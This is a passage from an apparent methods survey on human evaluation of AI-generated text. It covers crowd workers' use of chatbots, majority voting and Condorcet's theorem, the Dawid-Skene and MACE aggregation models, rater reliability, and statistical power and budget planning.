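This question is about content, but workers could answer it by reading the screen. The background sheet in the graphite study has the same purpose. Chen and colleagues also wanted to know whether each sentence matched a formula in a programming-style notation, and for this they used two computer science students instead of crowd workers.

Other questions of content are about ordinary readers' own reactions. When Zellers and colleagues asked which of two replies would be more helpful to someone seeking advice, they needed people with everyday experience. But "useful" can mean different things, and in a 2020 study of summaries cited by Gehrmann and colleagues, crowd workers found usefulness and repetition very hard to assess. The study recommended leaving those two criteria to experts and using crowds for the others, with care in interpreting the results.

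A large crowd also provides a variety of raters, so one person's strictness matters less. Freitag and colleagues used six professionals for each pair of languages, and for Chinese the strictest gave nearly twice as many penalty points as the most lenient. The results of a study with only one or two such raters would depend heavily on who they were.

Professionals also make mistakes. Karpinska and colleagues had two of the teachers rate 60 disputed stories again, and in about 20% of cases one of them disagreed with their own earlier score. After talking the stories over, the teachers agreed on 80% of them, but crowd workers usually have no way to discuss their ratings.

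Cost is a weaker reason to use crowd workers than it seems. Karpinska and colleagues paid $144 to have three workers rate each of 200 stories, and $187.50 for the same job from the teachers. Teachers they found on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, cost $262.50 and took about a week to rate both sets of stories. If researchers discard 42% of the workers' ratings as too hurried, a full set of usable ratings costs about $248. Crowd workers probably save more money when the criteria need scarcer experts, such as doctors or lawyers.

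### Workers who use AI

All these comparisons assume that the workers did the work themselves. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), a Swiss study, is the best-known evidence that many do not. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words, which is laborious for a person and easy for ChatGPT. Around 1 June 2023 they collected 46 different summaries from 44 workers. A program they had trained to tell older human summaries from ChatGPT's classed 21 of the 46 as machine-written, which gives the study's upper estimate of 46%. Counting only the summaries that the program rated at least 98% likely to be machine-written leaves 15, or 33%.

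Because there are so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 20% to 45% for the lower estimate and from 31% to 61% for the higher one. Records of what workers typed and pasted provide some support for the method, since the program classed as human all five summaries that involved no pasting.

A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the same task to 168 people on Prolific and estimated that about a third used AI. They then tried to discourage AI use among 720 more. The estimate was 28% with no measures in place and 16% when they asked workers directly not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy. Asking workers afterwards was not a reliable check, since only 11 of the 31 people who had left near-certain signs of AI use, such as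 pasting in parts of ChatGPT's web page, admitted it.

More recent figures for AI use vary widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 people in the United States a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They counted anyone who seemed to have used AI for at least one written answer, even if only to tidy the wording. The share was under 10% on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, although all participants had approval rates above 98%. Each version of the survey had only about 50 participants, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm which answers came from AI, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The lower figure for Prolific doesn't show that AI use there has fallen since 2023, because answering survey questions is a very different task from summarising medical research.

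Asking workers not to use AI may be enough on some platforms. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants to avoid it and found no AI use among them. On Mechanical Turk they disabled copying and pasting instead, and the quality of the answers got worse. Veselovsky and colleagues point out that blocking pasting also removes one of the best signs of AI use.

Researchers often rely on weak signs to decide whether a crowd worker's answer came from AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports a survey of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds. Forty-four believed they had received AI-written answers, and 64% of those 44 cited a writing style that seemed typical of AI. But Xu and Malkin cite a study by Fiedler and Döpke in which people did only slightly better than chance at spotting machine-written text. Researchers who judge by style will probably miss many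 AI answers and accuse some honest workers. These accusations can cost workers money, since 39% of the 44 had rejected submissions and the same share had blocked workers.

Software that fills in a whole survey by itself could be even harder to catch. Sean Westwood built such a program and argues that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a person, according to his paper's abstract, reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a platform that tracks its members' identities, devices and past behaviour. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, and one of them works for Prolific while another used to advise it. Their distinction is still useful.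 Xu and Malkin found no such programs among their participants, but they collected their data before these tools were widely available.

None of these estimates comes from a rating task. Workers rate an explanation with a click, so AI saves them reading and thinking rather than writing. Researchers also have no text to examine for signs of AI use. Test items with known answers may not reveal it either, since a good model may pass them more easily than a person.

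How much it matters if crowd workers consult a chatbot depends on the purpose of the study. If researchers only want to know whether graphite is a metal, a worker who asks a chatbot may give a better answer, but the researchers could have asked the model themselves for less money and with a record of which one they used. If they want independent human opinions, five workers who consult the same chatbot are closer to one rater than five, however well they agree. To check for chatbot use, researchers can ask for a short typed reason with each rating and record any pasting. But a worker can retype a chatbot's reason, so a study that depends on human judgment may need raters whom the researchers can supervise.

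## Combining ratings by majority vote

When several raters answer the same question about an explanation, researchers usually need a single label. A majority vote gives every rater equal weight and requires no information about who they are. Its justification is Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds only under conditions that raters of generated text often fail to meet.

### Why several raters can beat one

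In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group voting between two answers, one of them correct. Suppose each of three raters is right with probability 0.7, and one rater's mistake makes another's no more likely. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, because any of the three could be the one who errs. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is 78.4%. For an odd number of raters *n*, each right with probability *p*, the sum is

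$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

where *k* is the number of raters who are right. Five raters reach 83.7% and seven reach 87.4%.

Two extra raters can change the result only when the first three split 2–1 and both extra raters side with the minority. The first three favor the correct answer 2–1 with probability 0.441, and both extra raters are then wrong with probability 0.09, which lowers accuracy by 4.0 percentage points. The first three favor the wrong answer 2–1 with probability 0.189, and both extra raters are then right with probability 0.49, which raises accuracy by 9.3 points. The majority vote's accuracy therefore rises by 5.3 points, from 78.4% to 83.7%.

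The same calculation shows that a majority vote is less accurate than a single rater when raters are usually wrong. If each rater has a 40% chance of judging a fluent but invalid argument correctly, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%. By Condorcet's theorem, if raters err independently and share an accuracy above one half, the majority's accuracy rises with each pair of raters added and approaches 100%.

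### Competence, independence and one right answer

A rater can be right more than half the time overall but usually wrong about a particular kind of item. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), people are probably competent across guilty-or-innocent cases in general, but not across cases in which a witness seems honest and is lying. A well-written explanation with a false premise can mislead raters in a similar way. Researchers who test raters on known answers should therefore calculate accuracy separately for explanations that reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning, since a high score on obvious mistakes shows little about how well raters judge these.

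Independence is harder to secure. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe it as "notoriously violated". Raters who never communicate still read the same text, and many of them imperfectly remember the same chemistry from school. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors' votes often depend on a shared body of evidence, so the votes are not independent signs of what happened. Adding jurors then improves the reading of the evidence, but it can't help if the evidence is misleading.

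Suppose five of every six explanations are straightforward, and each rater judges them correctly 80% of the time. The sixth is misleading, and each rater judges it correctly only 20% of the time. Average accuracy is still 70%, but the raters now tend to make mistakes on the same items.

| Raters | Each 70% accurate, independent errors | Average 70%, one item in six misleading | Each 40% accurate, independent errors |
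|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 79.5% | 31.7% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 81.1% | 29.0% |
| Very many | 100% | 83.3% | 0% |

When raters share errors, going from one rater to five raises accuracy by 9.5 percentage points instead of 13.7, and adding more raters can't raise it above 83.3%, the share of straightforward items. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a theorem for mixtures like this one, in which helpful items are more common than equally misleading ones, and conclude that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". That is true of average accuracy, but on the misleading explanations a majority of five raters is right only 5.8% of the time, compared with 20% for one rater.

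Raters who consult the same chatbot also share errors. If the chatbot and the raters are each right 70% of the time, and each of five raters copies its answer half the time, their majority is right 75.2% of the time. If they all copy it every time, the majority is right 70% of the time.

The theorem also assumes that one answer is correct. If raters interpret "Is this explanation correct?" in different ways, the majority label only shows which reading was more popular.

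### Ten explanations and three raters

Suppose three raters judge whether each of ten explanations is sound, and vote as follows.

| Explanations | Votes for "sound", out of 3 | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | Sound |
| 5, 6 | 2 | Sound |
| 7 | 1 | Unsound |
| 8, 9, 10 | 0 | Unsound |

The researchers would report that 60% of the explanations are sound, but the verdicts on explanations 5, 6 and 7 each depend on one vote. If one supporter of 5 and one of 6 had voted the other way, the score would be 40%. If 7 had received one more vote, the score would be 70%.

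The labels also don't show how much the evidence for them varies. If half of all explanations are sound and raters are 70% accurate with independent errors, a 3–0 label is right 93% of the time. A 2–1 label is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single rater's answer, because two opposing votes cancel out. If only one explanation in five is sound, a 2–1 vote for "sound" has just a 37% chance of being correct. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) works out when a plain vote makes as few errors as any method could, which depends on how often raters err and how common each label is.

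Three independent raters who were each right 70% of the time would all agree on only 37% of explanations, yet these three all agreed on seven out of ten. They may be much more accurate than 70%, or they may be making the same mistakes.

The result can also depend on whether raters vote on the whole explanation or on its parts. The graphite explanation has two premises and one step. Suppose five raters check each part. One rejects the first premise, another rejects the second, a third rejects the step, and the other two accept everything. Every part passes by four votes to one, although three of the five raters think the explanation is unsound. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

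Voting on each part separately is usually more accurate than voting on the overall verdict if the questions are clear. Suppose each rater answers each question correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. A rater who judges all three parts of a sound explanation will then find no fault only 73% of the time. With five raters, a majority vote on the overall verdict would pass the explanation 87% of the time, while separate majority votes on the three parts would pass it 97% of the time. Both methods would reject an explanation with a single false premise more than 99% of the time.

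### Ties, scales and adjudication

With two labels and an odd number of raters, one label always gets a majority. A fourth rater can create a 2–2 tie, and if researchers break ties by tossing a coin, four independent raters of equal accuracy are exactly as accurate as three. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the combined rating is right 78.4% of the time in both cases. With three possible answers, such as "yes", "no" and "I can't tell", there may be no majority even with an odd number of raters, because three raters may each choose a different answer and five may split 2–2–1. Researchers can then recruit another rater, ask an expert or report the item as undecided, but they should choose the rule before they see which system it favours. If the claim is that explanations are sound, researchers can reasonably count an undecided explanation as not shown to be sound.

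A majority vote on an ordered scale ignores how far apart the scores are. Scores of 5, 5 and 1 have a majority of 5 and a mean of 3.7, while scores of 5, 4 and 3 have no majority and a mean of 4. The mean uses every score, but it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. The median, or middle score, requires only that the scores can be ordered, and a single extreme rater can't move it far.

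Neither method corrects for a rater's habits. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, describe biologists who scored sentences from research articles on a scale of 1 to 7. Some tended towards one end of the scale or towards the middle. If a strict rater scores more of one system's texts, that system's mean will be lower as a result. Researchers can avoid this by giving each rater the same number of texts from every system.

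In adjudication, another person, often an expert, decides the disputed items. An expert who reviewed only explanations 5, 6 and 7 would miss any mistake that all three raters shared. It is worth also sending the expert a random sample of the unanimous items, with the votes hidden.

### How Dawid and Skene estimate accuracy without an answer key

A simple majority vote gives careful and careless raters equal weight. If researchers knew how accurate each rater was, they could weight the votes. One rater who is 90% accurate should outweigh five who are 60% accurate and all disagree with that rater, since the one vote carries odds of 9 to 1 and the five together carry odds of about 7.6 to 1. But to measure a rater's accuracy, researchers need the correct labels, which they are still trying to find.

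Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, met this problem in medical records, where staff may record a patient's answers wrongly and nobody knows the true ones. Their solution estimates the labels and the error rates in turn. In a simple version, it works like this:

1. Give every item its majority label as a first guess.
2. Calculate how often each rater's answers match the current labels, and treat this as the rater's accuracy.
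3. Use these accuracies to recalculate the probability of each label for every item, so that votes from more accurate raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. From the second round on, the labels are probabilities, so a match with a doubtful label counts for less.

The full method estimates each rater's error rate separately for each true label. Suppose a lenient rater passes 95% of sound explanations and 50% of unsound ones. A "yes" from this rater is weak evidence, but a "no" is strong evidence because the rater is ten times as likely to reject an unsound explanation as a sound one. A rater who says "yes" 90% of the time, whether or not the explanation is sound, has no effect on the result.

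Passonneau and Carpenter give a worked example in which the method overturns a majority of two "sound" votes to one "unsound" vote (their two categories, renamed here). In the example, one explanation in five is sound.

| Rater | Vote | Chance of this vote if sound | Chance of this vote if unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sound | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| B | Sound | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| C | Unsound | 0.10 | 0.80 |

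Multiplying the starting probability by the chance of each vote gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975 for "sound" and 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768 for "unsound". Dividing the first number by the sum of both gives an 11% probability that the explanation is sound, although two of the three raters called it sound. Even if half of all explanations were sound, the probability would be only 34%, because C makes far fewer mistakes than A and B.

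The method depends on the majority being a reasonable first guess. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) describes the approach as "a popularity contest for labels". In the ten-explanation example, suppose rater C cast the odd vote on all three disputed items. The method scores A and B at 100% and C at 70% for agreement with the majority, then ignores C completely. This helps if C was careless, but it discards the expert's votes if C was the only rater who knew any chemistry.

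An estimate of exactly 100% is also a problem, because later rounds can't lower it. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, Gao and Zhou (2013) prevent this by keeping every estimate slightly above 0% and below 100%. They also prove that the method can recover the right labels in a case where most raters answer at random and a plain vote fails. But a plain vote is more reliable when raters don't behave as the model assumes.

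A small study may not have enough data for the full method. It estimates two error rates per rater when there are two labels, but 20 when there are five. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that this often leads to overfitting on small datasets, meaning that the estimates reflect chance patterns in the data. The simple version, with one accuracy per rater, reduces the risk. The original method also ignores how hard each item is. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) add item difficulty and how easily a rater could guess the answer.

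### MACE and the careless rater

MACE, the program that Zhang and colleagues used to filter their workers, uses a simpler model of rater error. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, designed it to handle workers who click quickly to earn more. In this model, a rater either tries or doesn't try on each item. Raters who try always give the correct label, while those who don't pick a label by personal habit, such as always choosing the first option, regardless of the item.

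The program estimates how often each rater tries, how each one rates items when not trying, and the correct label for each item. It starts from random guesses and refines them over 50 rounds, much as Dawid and Skene's method does. It repeats this process 100 times and keeps the run that best explains the observed ratings.

Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on Mechanical Turk data from three tasks for which experts had supplied the correct labels. In each task, MACE's trust scores had a correlation of 0.90 or 0.91 with workers' true accuracy. The correlation was 0.73 to 0.81 for how often a worker agreed with the others. MACE can also leave out items for which its confidence is low. On 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, it labeled 93% correctly. When it answered only the 75% with the highest confidence, it labeled 98% of those correctly.

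MACE assumes that raters who try are always right. This is reasonable for simple tasks with some careless workers, but not for the graphite explanation, where diligent people may accept a false premise. MACE would tend to treat their agreement as evidence that they had tried. Researchers can reduce this problem by including items with known answers, which the program can use to estimate how much to trust each rater. Even a few such items improved its accuracy in Hovy and colleagues' tests.

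### When the models beat a plain vote

In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) ran both methods on the same three tasks and on a fourth, Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players label how phrases in a text refer to things. The table shows the percentage of labels that matched the experts'.

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|
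| Choosing the meaning of a word | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Ordering two events in time | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Deciding whether a sentence follows from another | 90 | 92 | 93 |
| Phrase Detectives | 88 | 94 | 93 |

The models made no difference on the first task, where nearly every worker was right nearly every time. They helped most with Phrase Detectives, where a few very good players supplied most of the labels and many weaker players supplied the rest. Some players had admitted to spamming, and almost always chose the most common label. A majority vote counts those answers in full, while both models learn to ignore them.

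Across a wider range of data, Dawid and Skene's method has only a small advantage over a majority vote. *Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) compared methods on 19 datasets, most of them with about five or more labels per item. On average, a majority vote was right 82.0% of the time and Dawid and Skene's method 83.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract states that most such models do worse than a majority vote, but its results show that seven of the nine existing models had a higher average, though few were reliably better. The method the paper proposes reached 83.5% and was significantly better than voting.

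A plain majority vote is therefore a sensible default for a study with five screened raters per item. A model of rater skill is worth using when raters differ widely in skill and each has rated enough items for the model to estimate the differences. Running both takes almost no extra work, and an expert can check the items on which they disagree. Neither method corrects an error that most raters share, because the models, like majority voting, assume that raters err independently given the true label.

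### Whether to keep the disagreement

All of these methods produce one label per item, which some researchers argue is a mistake. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) divides researchers into those who try to resolve disagreement, by voting or by filtering out raters or items, and those who want to keep it as data. One way to keep it is a soft label, which records the proportion of raters who chose each answer. Explanation 5 would be labeled "67% sound" instead of "sound".

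The argument against majority voting is strongest for questions on which people reasonably differ. If two thirds of readers find a joke harmless and one third find it offensive, the label "harmless" omits the smaller group's opinion. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns that a model trained and tested on such labels may reproduce the majority's view. Carelessness also explains less of the disagreement than researchers might expect. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of people's comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error.

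Some questions have a right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when logicians vote on whether an argument is valid, logical facts determine who is correct. For example, the argument that all metals conduct electricity and graphite conducts electricity, so graphite must be a metal, is invalid however many people accept it. A soft label of "80% valid" would accurately report the raters' votes, but it would be wrong about the argument.

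*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* reports that raters disagree systematically about whether one sentence follows from another, a task that researchers once considered objective. Raters can disagree even though validity isn't a matter of opinion, because everyday sentences leave room for interpretation and people set different standards for what "follows" means. For example, someone who accepts any likely inference will say that "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" implies that a musician is performing, but someone who wants strict proof will say it doesn't, since the man could be an actor. If the instructions define the standard and the explanation spells out its premises, much of this disagreement should disappear, and what remains is more likely to be error.

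*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not assume in advance that disagreement is either error or information. That is a good starting point for a study of soundness, because a split vote may come from an ambiguous premise, a careless rater or the one person who noticed a mistake. Researchers can ask the dissenter for a reason and have an expert check it. They can then settle the label if the question has one right answer, or reword the question if it has two.

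Publishing the individual votes lets readers make their own checks. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of disagreement about what sentences and images imply, collected five labels for each of 225 items. Its measures of disagreement stayed stable when one vote at a time was removed from each item. On explanations 5 and 6, removing a vote for "sound" would leave a 1–1 tie.

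## How many raters and how many items

Most studies of generated text use three to five raters per item, usually without calculating whether that is enough. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 41 papers from a leading conference on language technology. Of the experiments in those papers, 57% collected three ratings per item, and for another 34% the paper did not give the number. 69% of the experiments covered 100 items or fewer. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) still describes three to five raters per item as standard practice.

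Researchers can use a power analysis to work out in advance how much data they need. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) looked for one in 39 papers that used people to evaluate summaries and found none. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers from 2023 to 2025 and called the practice "exceedingly rare".

The number of raters and items a study needs depends on what the ratings are for. To get the correct label for each item, researchers need several raters per item, because one careless answer can make a label wrong. To find out which of two systems is better, they need many items, and mistakes on single items matter less as long as they don't favour one system. To learn how opinions vary, such as what share of readers find a joke offensive, they need enough raters per item to estimate that share.

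### How reliable an average is

When raters score explanations from 1 to 5, the scores vary partly because some explanations are better than others and partly because raters disagree about the same explanation. Single-rater reliability is the share of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) that comes from differences between the explanations. It is also the expected correlation between two raters' scores.

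If this reliability is 0.3, differences between items supply 30% of the variance and differences between raters supply 70%. Averaging five independent ratings divides the raters' part by five and leaves the items' part alone, so the reliability of the average is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7/5) = 0.68. The general rule is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910. For single-rater reliability *r* and *k* raters, it is

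$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

When *r* is 0.3, the mean of three raters has a reliability of 0.56, compared with 0.68 for five raters, 0.81 for ten and 0.90 for twenty. Going from three raters to five adds more reliability (0.12) than going from ten to twenty (0.09).

Researchers can also turn the formula round to find how many raters they need for a target reliability *R*:

$$k = \frac{R\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-R)}$$

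A common threshold for good reliability is 0.75. Reaching it takes seven raters if *r* is 0.3, but 27 if *r* is 0.1.

Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) used this method to plan *PainterBench*, a study in which crowd workers rated the creativity of drawings, most of them by AI models. From a pilot with 30 drawings, they estimated a single-rater reliability of 0.33, which meant they would need seven raters. But an estimate from 30 drawings is uncertain, so they used the bottom of its confidence interval, 0.21, and hired 12. In the full study, the average of the 12 ratings had a reliability of 0.80. That implies a single-rater reliability of about 0.25, at which the average of seven ratings would have had a reliability of only 0.70.

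The formula assumes that raters err independently. A mistake that most raters share looks like a real difference between items, so it raises the estimated reliability.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2015 study by Yvette Graham and colleagues, which found that crowds needed at least 15 ratings per item to score single sentences of machine translation accurately.

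### The chance of detecting a real difference

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a difference that exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Power rises with the size of the difference and the amount of data, and falls when the data are noisier.

Card and colleagues consider a case where 65% of people prefer system B to system A. With 100 people, at least 61 must choose B for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which happens about 83% of the time. With 25 people, at least 18 must choose B, which happens about 31% of the time. Eighteen out of 25 is 72%, so any study of 25 people that finds a significant preference for B overstates that preference.

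Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple formula for this kind of comparison. If the true share of judgments favouring the better system is 0.5 + *δ*, the number needed for 90% power is about

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

The constant is (1.96 + 1.28)² / 4, where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 1.28 from the 90% power. For 80% power, the constant falls to 1.96. Halving *δ* quadruples the size of the study.

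| Share preferring the better system | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 87 | 117 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 56% | 545 | 731 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,575 |

The group with the graphite explanation can use the same table. Suppose majority votes label 72 of its system's 100 explanations correct and 66 of a rival's, on the same 100 questions. The standard test here, McNemar's test, uses only the questions on which the two labels differ. Suppose 30 do, with 18 favouring the group's system and 12 favouring the rival. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven about 36% of the time.

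The six-point lead is therefore weak evidence. If the group's system really wins 60% of the questions on which the two systems differ, the group needs 196 such questions for an 80% chance of a significant result. Since the systems differ on three questions in ten, the group would have to test about 650 questions. With a total of only 100 questions, the chance is about 18%.

Card and colleagues also simulated studies in which workers score texts on a scale, using the variation they found in several large datasets. Under typical conditions, three workers and 100 items were too few unless the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale. That equals 0.8 points on a 1-to-5 scale, a very large improvement for a new system.

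### Dividing a fixed budget

A group that can afford 500 ratings could put one rater on each of 500 items or five raters on each of 100. The total is *N* items times *K* ratings per item. To estimate a system's average score, spreading the ratings over more items is better. The variance of the average is

$$\frac{\text{variance between items}}{N} + \frac{\text{variance between raters}}{N \times K}$$

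The variance of an average score comes from differences between items and from noise in the ratings. The noise part depends only on the total number of ratings, but the item part shrinks only when researchers add items. With single-rater reliability at 0.3, five ratings on each of 100 items give an average about as precise as one rating on each of 227 items. A group that needs only the average could therefore collect 273 fewer ratings by using more items.

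Riley and colleagues used real ratings of translations from English into German and Chinese to compare collecting more ratings per document with rating more documents. Three professional translators had rated every system's version of 181 documents. The researchers drew subsets of these ratings to simulate many smaller studies, then checked how often a repeat study agreed with the first on the direction of every significant difference between systems. One rating per document gave consistently more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents.

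The professionals knew the task well, and the data did not cover more than three ratings per item. Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons*, found the same pattern with Mechanical Turk workers, who chose the more natural of two sentences. In one closely matched comparison, picking a winner took an average of 281 judgments with one worker per pair and 668 with a majority vote of five workers.

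In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in simulations that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make comparisons more reproducible than spreading the same budget over more items. Even with 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item to find a significant difference by one common metric.

Riley and colleagues had people grade the systems' output. Homan and colleagues compared models that predict how people would rate something, such as how toxic a comment is, and checked the predictions against human ratings. Their result is therefore more relevant to testing a model judge than to ranking systems that write explanations.

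An answer key made from a few ratings can hide real differences between models. Suppose half of all readers would call a comment offensive, and one model correctly predicts 50% while another predicts 60%. With three raters, the observed share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Both models differ from that share by 25 percentage points on average, so adding more such comments would not show which is better. With 100 raters per comment, the average error is about 4 points for the first model and 10 for the second.

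The best split between raters and items also depends on the metric. Homan and colleagues found that adding raters helped most when the metric was the average size of each model's errors. Adding items helped more when the metric was the number of items on which one model came closer than the other, because a small change in an item's score often doesn't change which model is closer.

Their figures are rough because the datasets behind the two main simulations had only five ratings per item and the researchers had to assume how further ratings would be distributed. They also gave each model as many responses per item as there were human raters, so some of the benefit of a larger *K* may come from averaging out randomness in the models.

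### Raters who bring their habits with them

Homan and colleagues treated every rating as if it came from a different person. In most studies, one worker rates many items, so a strict worker lowers all of those scores. A repeat study with new workers can therefore differ more from the original than a simulation with independent ratings would predict.

In May 2026, Pandita and colleagues, a team with the same four members, corrected for this using a dataset in which 123 people had all rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. They ran simulated studies that drew raters separately for each item, then others that kept each rater's answers together. Keeping the answers together raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100, the largest they tried, for the metric based on average error. On a dataset of toxic comments, it raised the best number from 9 to 20 and the total ratings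 needed for a significant result from 500 to 1,000.

The figures for toxic comments are less certain because each comment had only about five real ratings, which the simulations reused to imitate 20. The metric mattered here too. The total number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 when Pandita and colleagues reduced the ratings to the most popular label and measured accuracy, though one rating per comment was still best.

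Rater habits also matter when people grade text directly. If the same three workers rate everything and one of them prefers one system's style, adding items will not remove the effect of that preference. Card and colleagues included such preferences in their simulations, which helps explain why they recommend more workers. A study can use one rating per item and still have many raters, each judging a small share of the items.

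Having the same person rate every system's answer to a given question also makes the rankings more stable. In Riley and colleagues' English-to-German data, it roughly doubled their stability compared with assigning texts at random.

### Measuring how opinion divides

If half of all readers find a joke offensive, the share in a sample of five raters will typically be off by about 22 percentage points. The typical error falls to 11 points with 20 raters and about 5.5 with 80. Two raters per item are enough if a study measures only the average disagreement across a whole dataset, because chance errors on single items largely cancel out.

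Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, studied polarization, which is high when ratings form separate clusters. Scores split between 1 and 5 are polarized, while scores gathered loosely around 3 are not, even though raters disagree in both cases. Estimates of polarization became more stable as raters were added, but improved little after about 20 per item. Only two of the four datasets had enough raters to test this, and both consisted of chatbot conversations rated for safety, so that figure may not hold for other tasks.

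This does not contradict the best value of 100 that Pandita and colleagues found on one of the same datasets, because they were trying to detect a small difference between two models, while Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos were estimating how divided people are.

### Adding raters only where they help

Researchers who want a label for each item can save money by collecting ratings only until the majority is certain. If two raters agree, a third can't change the result. Two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of items, so hiring a third only after a disagreement takes an average of 2.42 ratings per item and gives the same labels as always hiring three. With up to five raters, stopping at three matching votes takes an average of 3.9 ratings. But items then have different numbers of ratings, and Fleiss' kappa in its usual form requires the same number for each.

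Adding a third worker only when the first two disagree is less useful for comparing systems. In the Mechanical Turk comparison that took 281 judgments with one worker per pair, this method took 430. It required fewer judgments than using five workers on every pair, but the extra judgments would still have been more useful on new pairs.

Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues also stopped collecting judgments as soon as one system was clearly ahead. This can save many judgments when the systems differ greatly, but checking after every judgment makes it more likely that one system will appear better by chance. Their test is meant for a sample size fixed in advance, so the real risk of a wrong decision is higher than the 0.1% they set. Researchers who want to stop early should use a test designed for repeated checks.

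Evaluators can also sample a few judgments on each type of question and then concentrate on the types where the systems seem to differ. Lee proves that this can't help much when the difference is spread evenly over many types, as it usually was in the datasets examined. It can help when a few types account for most of the difference, but the result then describes performance on those types, not overall performance.

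### Choosing the numbers

A research group can plan a study in four steps:

1. **Run a pilot.** Have about ten raters score 30 items, using the final questions and the same recruitment method. Published studies are often little help here. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 rating and labeling tasks and found that papers often leave out agreement values.
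2. **Estimate single-rater reliability.** Calculate its confidence interval and plan with the lower end.
3. **Choose *K*, the ratings per item.** To rank systems, use one rating per item, with a second on some items to monitor agreement. For dependable scores on single items, use the Spearman–Brown formula. To measure how opinion divides on each item, start with about 20.
4. **Choose *N*, the number of items.** Decide on the smallest difference between systems that would matter, then calculate how many items are needed to detect it.

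Lee suggests estimating the difference from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, but this is risky. In Lee's own example, 56% of 50 judgments favour one system, which leads to a target of 731. The 95% confidence interval for that 56% runs from about 42% to 70%, so the pilot doesn't show which system is better. Choosing a difference that would matter in practice is safer.

Suppose the group wants to compare two systems' average scores on a scale from 1 to 5, and a difference of 0.2 points would matter. In the pilot, single ratings have a standard deviation *s* of 1 point, and the lower estimate of reliability *r* is 0.3. Both systems answer the same *N* questions, and a good answer from one says nothing about the quality of the other's. For 80% power to detect a difference *d*, the group needs

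$$N = \frac{7.85 \times 2s^2}{d^2}\left(r+\frac{1-r}{K}\right)$$

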